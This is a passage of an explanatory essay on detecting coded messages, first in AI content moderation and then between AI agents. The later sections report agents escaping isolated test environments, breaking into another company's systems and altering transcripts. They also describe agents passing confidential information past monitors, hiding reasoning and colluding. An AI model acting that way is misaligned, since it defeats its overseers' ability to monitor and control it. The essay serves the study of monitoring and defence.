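Banks also search their traders' messages for signs of market abuse. The same arithmetic applies, because very few messages are about rigging a price and traders use plenty of slang and in-jokes.

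### Platforms hand moderation to language models

Social media companies monitor many more people than prisons or banks do. In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would move more of its content enforcement to advanced AI over the next few years (Meta, 2026). The company claims that these systems can adapt to niche subcultures and to fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang, in languages spoken by 98% of people online. It also says that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

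By June, language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, according to Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026). The company aimed to automate at least 90% of reviews for some types of violation by the end of the year. It told the Financial Times that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations.

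These figures are all relative to human reviewers, whose error rate Meta's announcement doesn't give, so they are consistent with either very high or very low precision. Suppose the reviewers performed like the monitor in the worked count, with 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. A model that caught 10% more and raised 13% fewer false alarms would produce 99 correct flags and about 8,700 false ones, which would raise precision from 0.9% to 1.1%. Meta's actual precision is probably much higher, because reviewers mostly see posts that a user or a program has already singled out.

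One absolute figure has leaked from Meta, though it concerns an older system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites internal documents in which Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%, because few people could have used the site in Arabic if the software had deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts.

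TikTok is making the same change as Meta. It announced in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*).

### The case for models, and against

Supporters of replacing older methods with language models point out that a keyword filter can't distinguish a soybean recipe from an insult, whereas a model can use the rest of the sentence. When GPT-4 was given passages from Reddit and Congress that contained a listed dog whistle, it classified fewer than 17% of them as coded, and it was usually right about those. A filter that flagged every match would have been wrong about most of the passages.

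Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* reports that some researchers argue models could apply moderation policies more accurately than earlier systems because they have learned from so much text. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, list potential benefits including fewer wrongful removals, clearer explanations to users, and better moderation in languages that have had little of it. York and McSherry (2026), who are otherwise critical in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, see the main benefit as people not having to look at as much horrific material.

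Missed codes also do harm. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes an AI-generated Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust and used a juice box emoji for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, expects language models to free human moderators for difficult cases like this, but isn't sure the models can interpret coded language themselves.

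Aswad and colleagues have the same doubt. They write that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim about code words and slang. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* quotes a Meta insider who says the models still remove or hide harmless posts. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told The Guardian in November that the systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that some moderation teams had shrunk by half. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional and repeated its test results. The employees may be seeing an unrepresentative share of failures, but outsiders can't check either account without the test data.

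The two sides may both be right, because a model can be more accurate than a reviewer on each message and still wrongly flag more people. Human teams can read only a small part of what people post, usually the most suspicious part. If 10% of the posts in their queue are coded, the example monitor has a precision of 91%. If a company then applies the same monitor to all posts, and one in 10,000 is coded, precision drops to 0.9% even though the monitor's error rates are the same.

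Critics also object to how little companies disclose. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bending the Rules* that there is a critical gap between platforms' written rules and what their AI systems enforce. An October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which Wallace quotes, found that platforms had revealed little about how these systems work or are tested. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces a study that will draw on early access to Meta's system. Other researchers can't repeat the work because that access is confidential.

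Two incidents from autumn 2026 show how hard it can be to get an explanation. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action to encourage early voting. A spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts.

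In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta had restricted its posts and that automatic translation had changed a comment's description of his opponent from future prisoner to future president. Meta blamed technical errors, but prosecutors argued that this didn't explain why the errors differed between the candidates. Neither incident is known to involve a misread code. But a president and a national movement both had trouble finding out what had happened, which suggests that a wrongly flagged person would too.

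### Can human review fix this?

Companies often answer worries about false alarms by promising that a person will check each flag. In the worked count, that person would have to read 10,089 flags to confirm at most 90 coded messages. At two minutes per flag, this would take 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

Suppose each reviewer confirms 90% of the coded messages and clears 95% of the innocent ones. The table shows what remains after a second reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, checks the messages the first confirmed.

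| | Coded messages still flagged | Innocent messages still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After one reviewer | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| After two reviewers | 73 | 25 | 74% |

The first reviewer clears about 9,500 innocent messages, but six in seven of the remaining flags are still wrong. The second reviewer raises precision enough that it might justify some kind of action. By then the reviewers have also wrongly cleared 17 of the 90 coded messages that the model caught, and review cannot recover the ten it never flagged.

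These assumptions are generous, because reviewers lack the speakers' key just as the model does. The Navy investigators who went looking for Dorothy used human judgement and still reached a false conclusion. The outsiders who read hard Discord messages understood most of them only once they could read the whole channel and use outside sources. If such research took 20 minutes per flag instead of two, the reviewer in the worked example would need 84 weeks.

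The two reviewers may also make the same mistakes, particularly if both read the model's explanation first. A fluent account of what "lovely weather" secretly means could make an innocent remark look sinister to both of them. Reviewing so many false alarms is also bad for concentration, because a reviewer could reject every flag without reading it and be right 99.1% of the time.

Meta increasingly uses another model as the reviewer. The Decoder reports that the company trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers. The models could easily learn those reviewers' misunderstandings of slang and dialect. A second model could still be useful if it made different mistakes from the first, but someone would have to measure whether it does.

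Companies can also reserve human review for a few important cases. According to Wallace, Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. That is feasible for a handful of accounts but not for everyone a monitor flags. Chance and Chang propose that people judge the kinds of speech whose meaning depends on the speaker, and that software handle the rest. This would use reviewers' time where it helps most, though they would have to judge reclaimed slurs, jokes and suspected codes. Even Chance and Chang's annotators, who belonged to the communities in question, often disagreed.

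Human review works better when it can draw on new evidence, which an appeal can provide. A moderator who receives an appeal can ask the speakers what they meant, unlike someone who only overhears them. The speakers may be able to explain a private joke in one sentence, although a guilty person could offer the same explanation. EFF therefore recommends that users be able to supply context and that human moderators decide appeals promptly.

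Meta said in March that people would still play a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that often the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was through more AI.

People can appeal only decisions they know about. Someone who loses an Instagram account will notice, but a prisoner may never learn that a model mistook a family nickname for a drug name.

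## Can an AI monitor catch AI agents that coordinate in code?

AI agents are models that carry out tasks by running software and sending messages. They often work in groups and write to each other in ordinary language. A monitor that reads those messages is an overhearer, just as it is when it reads people's messages. But if the agents have a code, its key will probably come from a different source than the key to a human group's code.

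Human groups tend to leave evidence of their keys. Forum users explain slang to newcomers, for example, and researchers publish glossaries. But when two agents have just started working together, nobody has written about their code, so a monitor can't look it up and can't have learned it in training.

On the other hand, the people who run the agents control most of the places a key could come from. If two agents understand each other because they share the same training, an overseer can run another copy of the model and ask it what a message means, which police can't do with a human suspect. If they understand each other because of earlier exchanges, the overseer can keep a complete record of those. The overseer may also be able to rerun a situation with one message changed, or examine a model's internal activity while it works.

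These advantages are lost if nobody has prepared to use them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the reports on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. It also couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer access. According to Henry, neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone examining the models' internal activity.

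### Shorthand that people can follow

Models don't automatically shorten their names for things as the tangram players did. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which even highly capable models kept writing detailed descriptions of pictures they had already described several times.

They trained models to do better at a similar game, in which a speaker describes one of four pictures and a listener guesses which one it is. A game has 20 turns, so each picture comes up five times. In training, two models played each other. On each turn the speaker wrote four descriptions, and the listener guessed from each. The speaker then learned to prefer the shortest description that had worked over any that was longer or had failed. The training examples included no conversations in which people had developed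 shorthand.

The trained speaker, a version of Gemma 3 12B (2025), then played with human listeners. With photographs, its messages got 41% shorter over a game while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, the messages got 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The model mostly shortened its messages by reusing some of its earlier words and dropping others. In one game it described a tangram as having a "triangle tail", then left that detail out of later turns without confusing the listener. By the end of a game, people responded faster to this model than to models without the training.

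The reward had to include both success and brevity. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded a model only for success, its messages got 7% longer over a game. When they rewarded only brevity, the messages were short, but the listener (GPT-5 mini in this test) did little better than guessing.

Ordinary commercial pressure could produce shorthand between agents, since companies want agents to succeed and longer messages cost more to generate. The shorthand in this study was easy to follow, partly because the listeners had been there from the first turn and learned the right answer after every guess. The study didn't test overhearers who joined late, and people who joined late in Schober and Clark's experiment had much more trouble.

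### Agents that could send only numbers

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, studied agents that can exchange only numbers. They started with GPT-4o (2024). A larger follow-up with the same main title added DeepSeek-V3 (2024), Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and Mistral Large (2025), and covered 26,880 games.

Two agents running the same model played one of four standard games from game theory, in which each player decides whether to cooperate. In Stag Hunt, for example, the players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. The researchers told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. Before deciding, each agent sent the other a message of exactly ten numbers. The researchers gave no instructions about what the numbers should mean. In other versions, the agents wrote in English, sent nothing, produced ten "random" numbers,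 or saw ten numbers from a random number generator.

When the numbers were meant as a message, the agents mostly repeated a few values from the game's scoring. In Harmony, a game where mutual cooperation earns each player 5 points, fives made up 65% of the numbers GPT-4o sent in single-round games and 83% in ten-round games. The other models also relied on a handful of numbers.

Next, Buscemi and colleagues tested whether the numbers affected the agent that received them. For each combination of model, game, personalities and number format, they checked whether the receiver's decision depended on the most common number in the message. The table shows how many combinations had a statistically significant link. About 5% would show one by chance.

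| Where the numbers came from | Single-round games | Ten-round games |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sending a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| An agent asked for random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| A random number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

The agents reacted to numbers that another agent produced but ignored real noise. In single-round games, they reacted about as often whether or not the other agent was trying to communicate. This result conflicts with the smaller study, which concluded that numbers matter strategically only when agents produce them to coordinate.

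But the agents don't seem to have had a shared code. In Stag Hunt, the cooperative agent often sent ten fours while the selfish one sent ten threes. The cooperative agent cooperated after nine of 18 such exchanges and refused after the other nine. In another game, one agent sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on), and the other continued it correctly but then declined to cooperate.

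Exchanging numbers had no consistent effect on cooperation either. It lowered cooperation from 52% to 35% in single-round Stag Hunt when one GPT-4o agent was cooperative and the other selfish. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 53% of the time after exchanging numbers, compared with 2% after exchanging messages in English.

These experiments are weak evidence about covert coordination, because the researchers told the agents to send numbers and the agents had nothing to hide. The larger study's term for this, "instructed signalling", is more accurate than the smaller study's "covert communication".

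Buscemi and colleagues recommend that monitors focus on the agents' messages rather than their behaviour. They measured how evenly the agents spread their choices over different numbers, on a scale where 1 means every number is equally common. In single-round games, GPT-4o's messages scored 0.39 to 0.50, its "random" numbers about 0.96 and the generator's numbers 0.98. Every model's numbers fell short of true randomness, but the effects on behaviour varied by model.

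This advice makes sense for a channel where innocent messages would look random, which ordinary sentences never do. Even when the messages are numbers, a pattern doesn't establish a meaning, as the fours and threes in Stag Hunt show.

### Shorthand, accident or concealment?

Suppose an agent that orders supplies writes "Usual for Tuesday" to an agent that books deliveries. A monitor could flag the phrase as unexplained in any of three situations.

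An unexplained phrase between agents may be useful shorthand for an order they have placed forty times, and a monitor with the full record can look up an earlier order to see what the phrase means. Most unexplained phrases between agents are probably like this, so a monitor that treated them all as suspicious would run into the base-rate problem again, with most of its alerts being false alarms.

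The phrase may also affect the second agent in a way neither agent intended. For example, if short messages used to arrive on busy days, the booking agent might now order a bigger van whenever it receives a short message. The overseer would have to notice what tends to happen after short messages, because the phrase has no hidden meaning to interpret. The agents that reacted to each other's "random" numbers are the closest experimental example.

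Or the phrase may pass on something the first agent was told to keep secret. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some pairs of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, learned to pass on confidential information without a codebook, even though a monitor screened each message.

The wording could be identical in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the overseer needs to know what information reaches the second agent and whether that agent is allowed to have it.

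### Measuring what a message gives to an insider

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The usual way to detect it is to compare a suspicious text with normal text, but nobody has a reliable sample of normal text for a model's reasoning. Models differ in how they write, and collecting harmless examples would require already knowing which ones hide something.

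Anwar and colleagues start from the fact that people and agents hide messages for a purpose. A hidden message should therefore improve the decisions of someone who can decode it more than those of someone who can't. Their measure compares a *receiver*, which may have the key, with a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have the key.

Both parties get the same task, chosen by the auditor. X is the information they have anyway, Z is the message, Y is the right answer, and u is the score for an answer. V is the set of decoding methods available to a party, d is one of those methods, and E means the average over many cases. The best average scores a party can get without and with the message are

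U(without Z) = max over d in V of E[ u(Y, d(X)) ]

U(with Z) = max over d in V of E[ u(Y, d(X, Z)) ]

The difference is the amount of information in the message that this party can use:

I = U(with Z) − U(without Z)

The *steganographic gap* is how much more the receiver gains than the sentinel:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

The normalised gap is the gap divided by I(receiver). It is 1 when the message helps only the receiver and 0 when the message helps both equally.

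For example, suppose a purchasing agent knows which of two sealed bids is lower and must keep this secret. It sends routine notes about delivery times to a second agent. The auditor asks the second agent which bid is lower, with and without a note, then asks a sentinel the same question. Guessing gives the right answer half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four possible results.

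| | Receiver without note | Receiver with note | Sentinel without note | Sentinel with note | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the receiver can decode it | 50 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 1 |
| The sentinel decodes some of it | 50 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Anyone can decode it | 50 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| The receiver already knew | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 0 | undefined |

In the first and last rows, the insider chooses correctly 90% of the time with the note, and the outsider 50%. But in the last row the note contributes nothing, because the insider had learned the answer some other way. An auditor who didn't also run the test without the note would wrongly blame the note.

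In the third row the gap is zero even though the notes reveal the secret. The gap measures whether a message is hidden from the sentinel, so the auditor also has to check whether the sentinel has become able to answer the question.

The measure compares averages, so it needs many messages. A receiver that only guessed would be right about a single note half the time, but right about 18 or more of 20 notes only about once in 5,000 attempts. The measure is therefore little help with phrases that two agents use only once, including those that no eavesdropper can decode.

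### Tests on planted codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had planted themselves, because they considered current models' ability to hide reasoning still rudimentary. Most of the models were small versions of Qwen2.5 (2024). In each test, the same model was both sender and receiver. It wrote down its reasoning and then used it to answer a question.

In one test, models tracked a series of coin flips using code words, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. When the receiver and the sentinel were the same model, the normalised gap was about zero. When the receiver used four code words, the gap was 0.92 if the sentinel knew none of them and 0.29 if it knew two.

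Another test showed that the result depends heavily on the auditor's question. The researchers scrambled the words in some written reasoning but left the numbers alone. The gap was near zero when the task was to answer the original question, because the numbers were enough, but it was large when the task was to say whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation. An auditor who asked only for the answer would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

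The researchers also trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone if the applicant was English and a positive one if the applicant was Welsh. The trained model and a version without this training both predicted the loan decision from the summary correctly 88% of the time, so the measure found no hidden code. That is correct by its definition, since any capable reader can pick up on tone. But the summaries still discriminated by nationality, and a monitor looking only for secret codes would have missed this.

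### What an auditor needs

According to Anwar and colleagues, the measure works only under three conditions. The auditor must be able to intercept the message and show it to each party separately. The auditor must also be able to see how each party would respond without letting the response do real harm. Finally, the message must have an effect that shows up during the test, because an agent that stores the information for later use will look innocent.

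AI agents often meet the first two conditions, but people almost never do. An auditor can give the same note to fresh copies of an agent as many times as necessary, in an environment where the agent's decisions have no consequences. An auditor can't repeat the test this way on a prisoner, who would remember the letter from the first reading. Investigators couldn't have run this test on the main model after the OpenAI incident, however, because it was no longer available.

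The auditor also needs a task with known right answers, so in the example somebody has to think of asking about the bids. If the notes were about something else, such as when an inspector is due, the gap on the bidding question would be zero. Anwar and colleagues suggest a set of tasks based on known threats, which helps with the dangers people have thought of.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the agents are hiding anything on purpose. The sentinel may be a weaker model, or the auditor may have prompted it badly. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code.

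Innocent shorthand could pass that test too. If the auditor asked what the agent had ordered, the gap would be large, because even a highly capable stranger might not know what "Usual for Tuesday" refers to. A better check is to ask about information the receiver isn't supposed to have, such as which bid is lower. Shorthand about deliveries shouldn't help anyone guess that.

The test could also miss a code if the receiver deliberately did badly on it. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder to do undetected than in most tests of behaviour, partly because auditors can keep the sentinel's identity secret or use several sentinels at once.

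### Is it enough to read the messages?

Companies could avoid most of this work if better models could understand the agents' messages just by reading them. Some evidence suggests this is possible. When Anwar and colleagues made two Qwen2.5 sentinels reason for longer about the coin-flip code, the gap shrank, and the sentinels more often worked out that "Sun" meant heads, even though no one had given them the key.

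The most capable model may not be the best at reading a code. In another of their tests, the receiver was a version of GPT-4.1 (2025) that they had trained to write its reasoning in cipher. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than sentinels based on the more advanced GPT-5. This may be because models from the same family have similar habits, in which case an overseer could use another copy of the agent as a monitor. GPT-5's stricter safeguards may also have hindered it. Two copies of the same model had no obvious advantage as partners in Decrypto, so shared training doesn't always help.

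Henry quotes OpenAI's claim that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system wasn't running at the time. This is OpenAI's own judgement after the event, but it suggests that some monitoring failures are unrelated to how well the monitor reads.

Part of the argument against relying on readers is that no reader can decode a private agreement that left no trace. If the overseer has a complete, untampered record of earlier exchanges, such agreements should be rarer among AI agents than among people, who can meet face to face. A monitor that sees only one message at a time loses this advantage.

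Newer models may also put less of their thinking into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's researchers have become more worried about this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If agents coordinate through text, a monitor would still have their messages, but it would have less evidence about why an agent chose a particular wording. The reason for the wording is often what distinguishes shorthand from concealment.

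Monitoring models' internal activity could fill some of that gap. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) detected planted collusion among small models in a simulated auction by combining signs in their internal activity with changes in their bids. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. The tool revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying this kind of monitoring has become more urgent, which suggests that it isn't ready to replace reading the messages.

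Buscemi and colleagues advise monitors to give agents' actions less weight than their messages, while Anwar and colleagues base their whole measure on actions. The two positions can be reconciled. Buscemi and colleagues found that the overall level of cooperation was a poor sign of signalling because each model had its own habits. Anwar and colleagues account for those habits by comparing how the same agent behaves with and without a particular message. Buscemi and colleagues' test of whether receivers reacted to the numbers is closer to this comparison than to their general advice. So a monitor will probably learn little about agents' codes by only watching what they do, but it may learn a lot if it can change a message and observe the effect.

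That kind of test takes too many resources to run on every message. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening with less demanding statistical checks first and saving their test for cases that need a closer look. But the screening may miss a code that looks like ordinary business, in which case the code would never reach the second test.
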